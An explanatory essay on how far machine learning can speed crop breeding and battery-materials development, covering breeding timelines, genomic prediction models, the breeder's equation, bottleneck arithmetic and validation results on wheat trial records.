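# AI in Crop Improvement and Materials Discovery: Whether It Can Provide More Resources for More People

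## How new crops and new materials reach general use

Plant breeders cross and select crop plants so that their descendants yield more, resist disease or suit a particular climate. Materials discovery is the search for substances with useful properties, such as compounds that store charge in a battery or membranes that remove salt from seawater. Researchers in both fields now use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past measurements and uses them to estimate results nobody has measured. This lets a breeder discard most plants, and a chemist most compounds, before spending a season or laboratory funds testing them.

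Optimists expect that using AI to find better seeds and materials will give more people more to live on. They argue that the search has been the slow part, so speeding it up will bring better harvests and cheaper energy sooner. Sceptics argue that most of the time and money is spent after the search, and that people can go short even where supplies are ample.

In *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (2026), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues are hopeful about crops. They say a new variety takes a decade or more to reach the market, and they credit AI tools with greatly shortening that time. In *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024), the International Energy Agency (IEA) was also fairly enthusiastic about AI, but judged that identifying a new energy material by computer is less than half of the task. How much AI can speed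 up either process depends largely on which stages take the most time.

### From a cross to a farmer's field

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed* describes a schedule for breeding wheat. In the first year, the breeders make 600 to 900 crosses in a greenhouse. They spend most of the next few years inbreeding the offspring. A wheat plant normally fertilises itself, and each selfed generation halves the share of genes for which the plant carries two different versions, so after five or six generations the offspring of a cross have become lines that breed nearly true. To weed out weak plants, the breeders sow the mixed offspring in years three and four at Mead, the station with the hardest winters, and infect them with stem rust, a fungal disease. They then pick 45,000 ears, sow each in a separate row in year five, and keep at most 1,800 of the rows.

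The breeders don't select for yield until year six, when they grow small plots at a single site and keep 285 lines that also make acceptable flour. In year seven they plant those lines at seven locations beside established varieties and keep about 56. A year later they are down to about 25. They spend the remaining years on further trials, including regional ones, and on milling and baking tests, adding a few new lines along the way. In year 12 they release one line if its performance warrants it. By then they will have looked at over 100,000 lines to find it, and tested it in over 100 location-years (a location-year is one place in one season).

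Varieties need to be tested in many places because their ranking tends to change from one place or year to another, which is called genotype-by-environment interaction. Suppose variety A gives eight tonnes a hectare at a wet site and four at a dry one, while variety B gives seven and five. Both average six. If breeders tested them only at the wet site, they would recommend A to everybody, including farmers on dry land, who would do better with B.

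Many countries also require official tests before a variety can be sold. In Britain, these tests check whether the variety is distinct, uniform and stable, and whether it has value for growers. They take at least two years, according to *Cereals National Listing* by SASA, the Scottish government's agricultural science service.

Someone then has to produce the seed. Wheat sown at 100 kilograms a hectare and yielding four tonnes a hectare multiplies fortyfold in a season, so one tonne of seed becomes 1,600 tonnes after two seasons, enough to sow 16,000 hectares. Computers cannot shorten those seasons, but breeders can start early. Breeders in Nebraska begin multiplying their best lines in year 11, before they have decided on a release. CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico, credits the same practice with the rapid spread of new wheat varieties in Nepal.

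The Nebraska calendar stops at release, so maize in Africa is a better guide to what comes afterwards. *Current warming will reduce yields unless maize breeding and seed systems adapt* (Challinor, Koehler and colleagues, 2016) divides the path into the selection of parents, breeding, national testing, seed marketing and adoption by farmers. It allows up to four years for finding parents, or none where a programme already has good ones, and six to nine years for developing inbred lines and hybrids. In the longest case, the path takes 34 years, with 13 for selection and breeding and 21 for testing, marketing and adoption. This worst case uses slow values at every stage, so it is not typical. It also slightly understates breeding time because it assumes two growing seasons a year, which much of the continent does not have. Still, where the path is slow, most of the time seems to pass after breeding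 is finished.

### What a model adds to breeding

Measuring plants is the bottleneck in the breeder's share of the time. In *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI*, written for the international research network CGIAR, Koo attributes much of the decade or more to this measuring, called phenotyping, which breeders still do largely by walking the plots and scoring plants by eye. Breeders can avoid some of this work by using DNA, which a laboratory can read from a seedling.

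A DNA marker is a position in the genome where plants of the same species differ, often by a single chemical letter. Most markers do nothing themselves. They are useful because they lie close to genes that do something, and plants tend to inherit the two together. Genomic prediction estimates how a plant will perform from its markers, using a model trained on plants that breeders have already tested in fields. Crossa, Martini and colleagues, in *Expanding genomic prediction in plant breeding*, give the basic model as

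y = μ + Mβ + ε

Here y lists the measured yields of the training plants and μ is their mean. M is a table of how many copies (0, 1 or 2) each plant carries of one version of each marker, β lists the effect of each marker, and ε is the variation in yield that the markers don't explain. If a marker's effect is 0.02 tonnes a hectare per copy, a plant with two copies has 0.04 tonnes a hectare added to its estimate. A plant's predicted yield is the mean plus the contributions of all its markers.

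The difficulty is that there are usually far more markers than tested plants. Endlessly many sets of effects will then fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict new plants badly. The usual remedy is to penalise large effects, by choosing the β that minimises

‖y − μ − Mβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where the first term measures the misfit to the training data and λ sets the weight of the penalty. GBLUP (genomic best linear unbiased prediction), the standard linear method, is essentially this calculation in another form, and Crossa and colleagues recommend it as the first thing a breeding programme should try. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can also pick up effects that do not simply add together, such as one gene mattering only in the presence of another. Whether that helps in practice is a matter for evidence. The usual yardstick is prediction ability, the correlation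 between predicted and measured performance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

Genomic selection means using such predictions to choose parents or candidates. In the Nebraska scheme, a breeder waits until year seven for the first yields from several sites. With a trained model, the breeder could cross promising young plants years earlier and fit more generations of crossing into the same period, even if each finished variety still went through all its trials. The aim is faster genetic gain, which is the yearly improvement in a trait due to breeding rather than weather or farm management.

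Gene editing lets breeders change chosen places in a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species, rather than select among the differences that crossing produces. In the common CRISPR–Cas method, a short guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the cell's imperfect repair of the cut can disable the gene there. A variant, base editing, changes single letters of the DNA. Tan (2026) counts getting the editing machinery into plants among the main bottlenecks. Editing works best for traits controlled by one or a few genes, such as some disease resistances. Genomic prediction is more useful for yield, which depends on a great many genes. Machine learning can help suggest which gene to edit, but the edited plant still needs field testing like any other new plant.

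Breeders can use machine learning to choose parents and to screen the early generations. Swanson and colleagues add that it can help search gene-bank records, many of which are in incompatible formats. CGIAR began testing field robots with cameras around 2022, and Koo expects its breeders to be able to score plots from phone and drone pictures soon. Breeders still need field trials, both to supply data for the model and to check it. Official tests and seed multiplication also still take seasons to complete. Koo describes chatbots that breeding partners could use in the near future to request suitable seed.

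Better seed does not always lead to a larger harvest, even when AI helps to breed it. The yield gap is the difference between what a field could produce with good seed and management and what it does produce. If a field could produce eight tonnes a hectare but produces three, the gap is five tonnes. A variety that raises the potential to nine only widens the gap to six if the farmer cannot afford to fertilize or water the crop. A variety that resists a local disease may raise the actual harvest with no change in management, so it matters which trait the breeder improves.

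### From a proposed compound to a factory

A new compound for the positive electrode of a lithium battery, the part that takes in lithium as the battery runs down, may start as a chemist's hunch. Increasingly, though, researchers pick candidates from a computer's ranking, which is usually based on density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation for computing a material's energy and properties. Calculating every electron's interaction with every other is impractical for all but the smallest systems, so DFT works from the electron density, or how thickly the electrons are spread at each point, and approximates the one part of the energy that has no usable exact formula. Researchers then compare the compound's energy with that of other compounds made of the same elements. If some mixture of those has a lower energy, the new compound will tend to break down into it. Machine-learning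 models trained on DFT results give similar estimates much faster, so researchers can now screen millions of candidates.

A predicted material is synthesizable if someone can make it in a laboratory by a workable route. Computed stability can neither establish this nor rule it out. Diamond exists even though it is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, while a compound calculated to be stable may never form because something else forms first. Chemists have to find starting ingredients, temperatures and heating times that work. The IEA warned in its 2024 commentary that working out how to manufacture AI-designed materials can create considerable extra work, and that people still have to test how a material behaves at different temperatures and beside the other parts of a device.

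At this stage, researchers make and measure small samples and small test cells. Some of this work now takes place in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Liu, who runs a company that sells this kind of discovery, concedes in *The next climate breakthrough may come from materials too small to see* that a promising molecule must also survive a real manufacturing process at a bearable cost.

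Most estimates of how long battery materials take to develop come from firms with a commercial interest, and each covers only part of the process. The head of the Belgian materials company Umicore put the research stage at five or six years, in a Financial Times report excerpted in HumanProgress' *AI to drastically cut time to develop new battery materials, say executives*. Pilot production follows and begins scale-up, the move from a laboratory sample to reliable production at industrial volume and acceptable cost. At the British innovation centre CPI (2026), pilot batches are 10 kilograms or more, and the aim is to keep the powder as pure and consistent as it was in gram quantities.

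Customers must also be convinced. Volta Foundation's *Defining Materials Qualification Pathways in the Battery Industry* (2026) defines a qualified material as one shown to be ready for commercial use in a particular cell or product, where it delivers a particular benefit. Qualifying for one battery therefore does not qualify a material for another. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) describes the sequence of samples that a cell maker submits for electric cars. The A-sample is a safe, working prototype of fixed size, and the B-sample has the final design. C-samples are made in series on a production line, and D-samples come from full-scale production, ready for the carmaker's formal approval. The number of cells on test rises from hundreds to tens of thousands over the sequence. *The A-Sample*, an account by the battery developer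 SES AI, allows one to two years for the B-sample stage alone. Frith and colleagues estimate that a new plant can take several more years from the first spending to the start of production. Together these steps probably take around a decade, before counting the other sample stages, although a company in a hurry will overlap some of them.

The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* reports that energy technologies ranging from air conditioning to solar panels took an average of over 30 years to go from invention to first commercial sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. These averages include years when there was little demand for the technology. Lithium-ion batteries went from a patented prototype in 1986 to a product in 1991, and the IEA notes that makers of portable electronics could charge enough to cover the high early cost. Sodium-ion batteries work on the same principles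 and have been in laboratories since the early 1980s, but the IEA dates their first storage installation to 2019 and their first use in a car to late 2023.

Machine learning helps at later stages of this path than it does in crops. It is best suited to proposing candidates, but self-driving laboratories also use it in synthesis. In cell testing, engineers can use it to estimate from early data how long a cell will last, which saves some of the charging and discharging. North American Clean Energy's *AI Set to Disrupt the Battery Supply Chain and Life Cycle* reports a market-research firm's view that this could cut cell development from years to months. A large battery plant can generate up to 10 billion data points a day, according to the IEA, and models can search them for faults. Machine learning does not remove the need to build the plant or to test actual cells, which carmakers insist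 on.

### Predicted, grown or made, in use

News about AI and new resources often runs together claims that need quite different evidence. It helps to sort them into three levels.

*Predicted* means that a model or calculation has given a result for a plant or compound, but nobody has yet grown or made anything based on it. This includes tests on past records, in which researchers withhold known yields from a model and check how well it predicts them. Such tests are a fair way to evaluate the model, but they don't involve growing any new plants.

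*Grown or made* means that somebody has sown the plant and measured it, or synthesised the compound and confirmed what it is. This level covers a wide range, from a plant grown in one greenhouse to one tested over 100 location-years, and from a few grams of powder to a D-sample. Battery engineers use a finer scale of technology readiness, which Malik, Bertens and colleagues (2024), in *A strategic approach to evaluating battery innovation investments*, group into basic research (levels 1 and 2), applied research (3 and 4), prototypes (5 and 6), field tests (7 and 8) and adoption (9 and above). University researchers mostly work at levels 1 to 4, according to Frith and colleagues, so a laboratory success usually still has to go through the more expensive half of the scale.

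*In use* means that farmers sow the variety or that buyers have the product. Official approval is not enough, since a registered variety can go unsold. Akbar-19, a wheat variety introduced in 2019, has reached this level. According to CIMMYT, it now covers 42% of the cultivated land in Pakistan's Punjab. That figure measures planted area and does not show who eats better because of the variety.

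## How much faster discovery could add, in theory

Two short calculations give a sense of the value of a faster search for better plants. The rate at which a breeding programme improves its plants can nearly double, but the time people wait for a given variety shrinks by less than a third, even if the search takes no time.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders estimate their rate of progress with a formula known as the breeder's equation:

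gain per year = (i × r × σ) / L

The genetic spread, σ, is the standard deviation, across candidates, of the part of a trait they pass on to their offspring. Selection intensity, i, rises as the breeder keeps a smaller share of the candidates, from about 1.75 for the best tenth to about 2.67 for the best hundredth. Accuracy, r, is the correlation between the candidates' estimated and true genetic merit. The cycle length, L, is the number of years between crossing one set of parents and crossing the best of their descendants.

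Accuracy is usually higher than prediction ability, because measured yields also reflect the soil and the weather. Breeders can't observe true genetic merit outside a simulation, so they approximate accuracy by dividing prediction ability by the square root of the trait's heritability, the share of the measured variation that is genetic.

If a breeding programme picks parents from field trials with a selection intensity of 1.75, an accuracy of 0.7 and a five-year cycle, it gains 1.75 × 0.7 / 5 = 0.245 genetic standard deviations a year. If the breeders instead used genomic prediction to pick parents while the plants were still young, accuracy might drop to 0.5, but the cycle might take only two years. The yearly gain would then be 1.75 × 0.5 / 2, or about 0.44, which is almost 80% higher because the shorter cycle more than offsets the lower accuracy. If one genetic standard deviation were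 worth 0.4 tonnes a hectare, the yearly gain would rise from about 0.10 to 0.18 tonnes a hectare.

With a two-year cycle, the programme would outperform the one with field trials as long as accuracy stayed above 0.28. The accuracy of real models has to be measured by testing them on past trial records. Cheap DNA tests may also let breeders screen more seedlings. If they could keep the best 1% instead of the best 10%, the gain would rise further, to about 0.67.

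Some schemes offer a smaller saving than cutting the cycle from five years to two. Nannuru, Dieseth and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance*, modelled a Norwegian spring wheat programme. In their design, one round of genomic selection together with winter generations in a greenhouse takes one year off the cycle, and two rounds take off two. They also modelled a more drastic scheme that adds speed breeding, which uses warmth, strong light and long days to make plants develop faster. Spring wheat can produce six generations a year this way.

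### Why the wait shrinks less than the rate grows

Suppose a variety takes 20 years to go from the first cross to wide use. Discovery, meaning choosing parents and finding the best line among their descendants, takes six of those years. Trials, official tests, seed multiplication and adoption by farmers take the other 14. If AI halves the discovery stage, the total falls to 17 years, a saving of 15%. Instant discovery would cut it to 14 years, a saving of 30%.

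More generally, if discovery takes up a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the saving is s × (1 − 1/k). In this example, making discovery ten times faster saves 27%, and any further speed-up can add at most three percentage points. Discovery's share of the total matters much more. In Challinor and colleagues' worst case for African maize, discovery took 13 of the 34 years, so making it instant would save 38%. If the IEA's "less than half" for energy materials also applies to time, no improvement in the search alone could halve the wait.

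These figures are consistent with a rate of gain that nearly doubles, because the two measure different things. A breeding programme starts new crosses every year. The cycle length determines how much better each year's crosses are than those of the year before, while the later stages determine how long any of them takes to reach a farmer. Breeders can use a variety's relatives as parents before the variety is finished. In the conventional scheme that Nannuru and colleagues modelled, 20 of the best lines go back into the crossing block after the first yield trial at several sites, while the candidates for release still face three more rounds of trials and then the official trials.

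If the programme with a gain of 0.245 switched to the quicker method today and the later stages still took 14 years, farmers would see no benefit for at least that long, because the varieties reaching them would come from crosses made under the old method. After that, the varieties on offer would improve by 0.44 standard deviations a year. By year 30, farmers could be growing plants about three genetic standard deviations better than they would otherwise have had, provided the genetic spread had not shrunk.

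For each year of delay between the breeder and the farmer, the farmer loses one year's gain, which is 0.245 standard deviations under the slow method and 0.44 under the quick one. Faster breeding therefore increases the loss from slow testing and slow seed supply.

### Simulated breeding programmes

However, the genetic spread shrinks as breeders select. When they keep choosing plants that carry the better version of a gene, eventually every plant has it, and selecting for that gene brings no further gain. The prediction model also becomes less accurate as the candidates become less like the plants it was trained on. The breeder's equation covers one cycle at a time, so researchers use simulations to study the long run. They create virtual plants with artificial genomes, cross them, add random noise to represent the effects of varying field conditions, select the best and repeat.

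In their review, *Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation*, Vieira, Nogueira and Fritsche-Neto (2025) report that genomic selection usually gave more gain per unit of time than selection on field results, mostly because of shorter cycles and better choice of parents. The advantage was clearest for traits such as yield, which depend on many genes and have low heritability, and largest in the early cycles. One scheme they describe splits a breeding programme into two parts. The first uses genomic predictions to choose plants and cross them rapidly, while the second develops the improved plants into finished varieties and supplies field data to retrain the model. In simulation, this scheme produced more than twice the gain of a conventional programme.

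But the same review found that genomic selection used up genetic diversity faster than field selection did and reached a plateau after fewer cycles. In some simulations field selection performed better, particularly where the effect of one gene depended on another.

A more recent simulation found little difference in yield between genomic and traditional breeding strategies. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* (Fritsche-Neto, Queiroz and colleagues, 2026) modelled seven strategies on a Louisiana rice programme and simulated each over 30 years, 100 times. Three traditional strategies selected on field results, and four used genomic prediction. All seven aimed for higher yield, less chalky grain and a stable plant height. Average yield rose by about 9.7 of the original population's genetic standard deviations under the genomic strategies and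 9.6 under the traditional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Most of the individual strategies did differ significantly from each other. The best genomic strategy reached about 10.3 and the worst about 9.2, below the traditional average. So how a programme combined its predictions for the three traits mattered more than whether it used genomic prediction. Genetic variance for yield fell faster under all four genomic strategies.

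It is hard to know how much weight to give the draw, because Fritsche-Neto and colleagues describe their cycle lengths in two conflicting ways. In the introduction, they write that every strategy had the same cycle length. If so, the comparison leaves out the main advantage of genomic selection, its shorter cycles, and the draw is no evidence against them. But in the methods, they give the traditional programmes a five-year cycle and the genomic ones a three-year cycle. The genomic programmes would then have completed ten cycles while the traditional ones completed six, and gained roughly 40% less per cycle, which would be a real warning about repeatedly selecting on predictions.

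Breeders can slow the loss of diversity by keeping more parents, avoiding crosses between close relatives and bringing in plants from outside the programme, but these measures all reduce gain somewhat in the short run. Vieira and colleagues also warn that simulated programmes tend to do better than real ones, and they treat simulated gain as a theoretical maximum. In simulations, the markers usually contain no errors, the genes usually don't interact, and the plants often perform the same everywhere. A doubling of the yearly gain is therefore better read as what a well-run programme might approach for a while than as a forecast for the next 30 years.

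### Sunlight, water and nutrients

A simulated rice plant can keep improving until its genes run out of variation. A real one has to make its grain out of something. Plant physiologists write the yield of a healthy, well-supplied crop as

yield = sunlight × share intercepted × conversion efficiency × harvest index / energy content

Conversion efficiency is the fraction of intercepted solar energy that ends up in the plant's dry matter. The harvest index is the fraction of that dry matter that people harvest, and energy content is the energy stored in each kilogram of it.

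The theoretical maximum conversion efficiency is about 4.6% for wheat and rice and about 6% for maize. About half of the energy in sunlight arrives at wavelengths that plants cannot use, and plants lose more to reflection, the chemistry of making sugar and their own respiration. Wheat and rice also lose energy when the enzyme that should capture carbon dioxide captures oxygen instead, a problem that maize largely avoids. Over a season, real crops usually reach less than half of the theoretical maximum.

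Suppose a wheat field receives 2,000 megajoules of solar energy per square metre over the season and the leaves intercept 90% of it. At the ceiling of 4.6% efficiency, the crop stores about 83 megajoules per square metre. Dry matter contains about 17 megajoules a kilogram, so that is about 49 tonnes a hectare. If half is grain, the yield is about 24 tonnes. At a more realistic efficiency of 2%, the yield is between 10 and 11 tonnes, about what a very good European farm harvests, compared with a world average of under four.

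Physics therefore leaves considerable room to raise potential yield, but large gains would have to come from improving photosynthesis itself. A dense modern crop already intercepts nearly all the light in the middle of its season, and wheat cannot put much more than half of its growth into grain without becoming too weak to hold the grain up. Whether engineers can improve photosynthesis has to be tested in field trials.

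Most of the world's farmland gets enough sunlight, but water can still limit yields. Leaves lose water whenever they open their pores to take in carbon dioxide. Agronomists commonly estimate that wheat can produce at most about 20 kilograms of grain per hectare for each millimetre of water that passes through the plants. With 200 millimetres, the limit is about four tonnes per hectare, however good the variety's photosynthesis. Breeders can still help by developing varieties with deeper roots or a growing season that better fits the rains.

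Nutrients set a similar limit. Wheat grain is about 2% nitrogen, so a harvest of eight tonnes a hectare removes about 160 kilograms of nitrogen, and a harvest of sixteen tonnes would remove about 320. That nitrogen has to come from the soil, fertiliser or other crops in the rotation. Otherwise the yield is lower or the grain contains less protein.

Materials have such limits too. Removing salt from seawater takes at least about one kilowatt-hour per cubic metre of fresh water if half of the seawater is recovered, and large plants now use about three. Even a perfect membrane could save only part of the energy they use.

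### More researchers for the same growth

Each further improvement may take more work than the last, even well below the physical ceilings. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in several industries, including American crops, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). For crops, they defined research productivity as the yearly growth rate of yields divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

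Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research effort grew much faster. Between 1969 and 2009, the effective number of researchers working on better seed rose 23-fold for both maize and soybeans. Bloom and colleagues put the average fall in research productivity for the four crops at about 6% a year, or about 4% if they also counted work on pesticides and other crop protection. (Cotton was an exception. On the broader measure its research productivity rose.)

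When research productivity falls 6% a year, it halves about every 12 years, so research effort has to double in that time just to keep yields growing at the same rate. If AI made every crop researcher ten times as productive, it would make up for about 38 years of decline at that rate.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) reject the inference. Their main objection is that Bloom and colleagues compare research with yield growth at about the same date, although farm research takes years to produce results and farmers take years more to adopt them. In the models that agricultural economists prefer, the effect of a year's research builds up and then fades over 35 to 50 years. It fades because knowledge goes out of date. For example, when a fungus evolves to overcome a variety's resistance, breeders have to replace the variety just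 to keep the harvest where it was.

They also counted the new varieties that wheat breeders produce. The United States got about four a year around 1920, between 20 and 30 around the end of the century and about 70 by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed at around 200 since 1970, so by this measure breeders have become more productive. Farmers have benefited from newer varieties. The average age of the varieties in American wheat fields, weighted by area, fell from 36 years in 1919 to nine in 2019.

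The disagreement is partly about what to count. Alston and Pardey count a variety that replaces one whose resistance has failed as output. Bloom and colleagues hardly count it, although the harvest would have shrunk without it. But Alston and Pardey accept that productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen, and that is the figure that matters for how much more food there will be, whatever the cause. Their argument about lags also implies that much of the benefit of better research tools today would arrive in the 2040s or later.

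A third explanation for the falling figures is that ideas haven't become harder to find, but the equipment needed to find them is in short supply. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk reach this conclusion in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, which studied patent applications across the American economy from 1968 to 2019. They found that researchers and research equipment complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. (Below 1, more of one does not easily make up for a lack of the other.) If crop research works the same way, a sudden abundance of AI researchers would soon be held back by a shortage of trial plots, greenhouses and harvesters.

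### Ten times faster, or as fast as the slowest stage

All of this assumes that AI helps with some research tasks and leaves the rest to people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead imagines systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work at 10 to 100 times human speed and run in millions of copies. They would analyse data, design experiments and direct laboratory robots or human assistants. He guesses that with them, biologists could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

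The argument for this starts with Amodei's view that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as gene editing or cheap DNA sequencing. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Many also don't depend on each other, so a large enough supply of talent could pursue them at the same time.

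Amodei also explains why the factor is ten rather than a hundred. Cells and animals take time to grow, some experiments depend on the results of others, data may be missing, and regulations and habits slow the work. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but not around the laws of physics.

The forecast of 50 to 100 years is for biology and medicine. The essay's one short paragraph on food suggests that AI could help bring about a "second Green Revolution" (the first was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s onwards). Amodei gives no yield figure. The paragraph is in a chapter on poverty and economic development, where he says he is less confident than he is about inventing new technology.

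How well the medical argument applies to crops depends a lot on how quickly researchers can check an idea. When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, often within minutes, and the system can correct itself and try again thousands of times. This is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. A wheat breeder has to sow a promising line and wait for the harvest, and even then the result is noisy, because a wet year may have made the line look better than it is. Even with a second season each year in the other hemisphere, a breeder can run only about 20 successive field tests in a decade. Planting at a hundred sites makes one season's results more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait for the next season.

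Genomic prediction is an attempt to check plants quickly, but it can be wrong. In the rice simulation, its accuracy for yield generally fell as breeders kept using it to select plants, whereas a proof checker doesn't become less accurate with use.

Amodei offers a partial answer from medicine. Drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked very well. Similarly, the number of field plots needed to detect a variety's advantage falls with the square of the size of that advantage, so a variety that yields 10% more than its rival needs about a quarter as many plots as one that yields 5% more. This could help in testing a gene that stops a devastating disease. It helps less with ordinary breeding for yield, which advances by a percent or two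 a year. Adding plots also can't show how a variety copes with a drought that hasn't happened yet.

Economists have built the opposing view into models of growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat output as the product of many tasks that depend on each other, which they call weak links:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((e−1)/e))^(e/(e−1)), with e below 1

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and e measures how easily one task can replace another. When e is below 1, total output can never exceed that of the weakest task, even if all the others become infinitely productive. With e = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1 / Σ(1/Yᵢ). This is the same sum as in the 20-year example, if Yᵢ is the speed of a stage and 1/Yᵢ is the time it takes. Discovery takes six years and the rest takes 14, so the whole chain takes 20 years and its speed is 1/20. Even infinitely fast discovery would raise that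 only to 1/14, a 43% increase.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the production of ideas as well as goods, and fit the model to American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, though not until around 2060. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) also showed that bottlenecks can hold growth back, and that growth can explode if AI completely takes over the production of both goods and ideas. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that the large gains will come only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

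In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blogger who follows Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly but still expects little effect on total growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor, an optimist, expects automation to come much sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Mainly for that reason, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes the weak links.

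That may be right for the economy as a whole, and forecasts of this kind depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can test yet. But earlier automation would do less for crops than for most things. In the growth models, the weak links are tasks that people still do, so automating those tasks removes the weak links. Some of the slow stages between a cross and a harvest are like that, such as scoring plots or processing an application for approval, but a growing season would take just as long if no people were involved.

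The most direct way to avoid waiting for a growing season is to make predictions reliable enough that breeders and officials are willing to skip a trial. In the 20-year example, each year of trials they dropped would shorten the wait by 5%.

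## Predicting crop performance: tests on past trial records

Before breeders or officials replace a trial with a prediction, they need to know how accurate the prediction is. Researchers can test this by withholding some past trial records from the model and comparing its predictions with them. One such study can cover more than a decade of harvests.

Recent tests on wheat yield have given prediction abilities of about 0.2 to 0.7. Much of that spread comes from which records the researchers withheld for testing. The choice between a neural network and an older statistical method has mattered less.

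### How GBLUP and neural networks make a prediction

GBLUP gives the same answer as adding up marker effects, but it works through the relationships between plants. It assumes that plants with similar markers have similar genetic values, meaning how far their genes move their yield above or below the mean. A table, G, holds the similarity of each pair of tested plants, and a list, c, holds the similarity of a new candidate to each of them. The candidate's predicted genetic value is then

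ĝ = c′(G + λI)⁻¹(y − μ)

where y − μ lists how far each tested plant's yield was from the mean, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance divided by the genetic variance. The noisier the trials, the larger λ is and the closer every prediction stays to the mean.

Suppose breeders have tested only two plants, unrelated to each other, and λ is 1. One yielded 0.8 tonnes a hectare above the mean and the other 0.4 below it. The formula halves these figures, to 0.4 and −0.2, because about half of any difference from the mean is probably noise. If the candidate's similarity is 0.5 to the first plant and 0.25 to the second, its predicted yield is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.15 tonnes a hectare above the mean. For a candidate with no relatives among the tested plants, the formula would predict the mean.

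Breeders can extend GBLUP with more similarity tables. One can represent interactions between pairs of genes. Another can represent genotype-by-environment interaction by multiplying the similarity of two plants by the similarity of the weather they grew in. A related plant's yield in a dry year then gets more weight in predictions for another dry year.

A neural network passes the markers through layers of simple calculations instead of using a relationship table. Each calculation multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function, such as turning negative sums into zero. During training, software adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the known yields. The nonlinear functions allow one marker's effect to depend on many others without anyone specifying how in advance. The network has to learn from the data much of what GBLUP assumes,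 so it usually needs more data.

### Why the hidden records decide the score

Trial records form a grid with a row for each plant and a column for each environment, meaning one site in one season. Researchers can hide scattered cells, whole rows, whole columns, or rows and columns together, and each choice imitates a different problem that breeders face.

Acharya, Garcia-Abadillo and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction norm modeling of high-dimensional genomic and environmental data*, tried all four on the same records, which covered about 3,200 wheat lines from North Carolina State University's breeding programme, grown in 25 environments between 2017 and 2023. The scores below are for yield and come from whichever of their five models did best in each test.

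| Plants | Environments | What a breeder would use it for | Prediction ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Known | Filling gaps where a line missed some trials | 0.51 |
| New | Known | Ranking untested lines from trials of other lines in the same environments | 0.41 |
| Known | New | Choosing among tested lines for a future season | 0.31 |
| New | New | Choosing among untested lines for a future season | 0.21 |

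A correlation of 0.51 accounts for about 26% of the variation in measured yield, and one of 0.21 for about 4%. Reading only the top row would make the models seem far more useful for choosing next year's untested lines than they are.

A "known" environment is a past season at a particular site, and that season won't recur. Predicting for known environments can help a breeder judge lines that weren't grown in a trial, but every crop a farmer has yet to sow will grow in a new environment.

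Acharya and colleagues also tested whether weather data improved predictions. For yield, it gave no significant improvement over a model that merely allowed related lines to respond differently in each environment. In new environments, their best model for yield used the markers and left out interactions with the environment, because the more elaborate models had fitted patterns that didn't hold there.

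### Thirteen thousand wheats in central Europe

*Predicting enviromically adapted varieties with big data* (Gogna, Kamali and colleagues, 2026) covered four times as many plants. It combined records for 13,285 winter wheats, roughly half inbred lines and half hybrids, from 31 central European sites and the harvests of 2010 to 2022. Most were elite material from more than 14 breeding companies. The data included nearly 10,000 genetic markers for each plant and over 98,000 yield figures in all.

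They first predicted each plant's average yield across environments, which is easier to predict than its yield in one place because luck and local effects partly cancel out. They split the plants at random into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. For inbred lines, a neural network scored 0.68, GBLUP scored 0.70, and a version of GBLUP that included interactions between genes scored about 0.76.

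Random splits overstate any model's prediction ability, because they usually leave a test plant's close relatives in the training data. The records came from seven series of experiments, so Gogna and colleagues next tested prediction on whole series left out of training, and prediction ability roughly halved.

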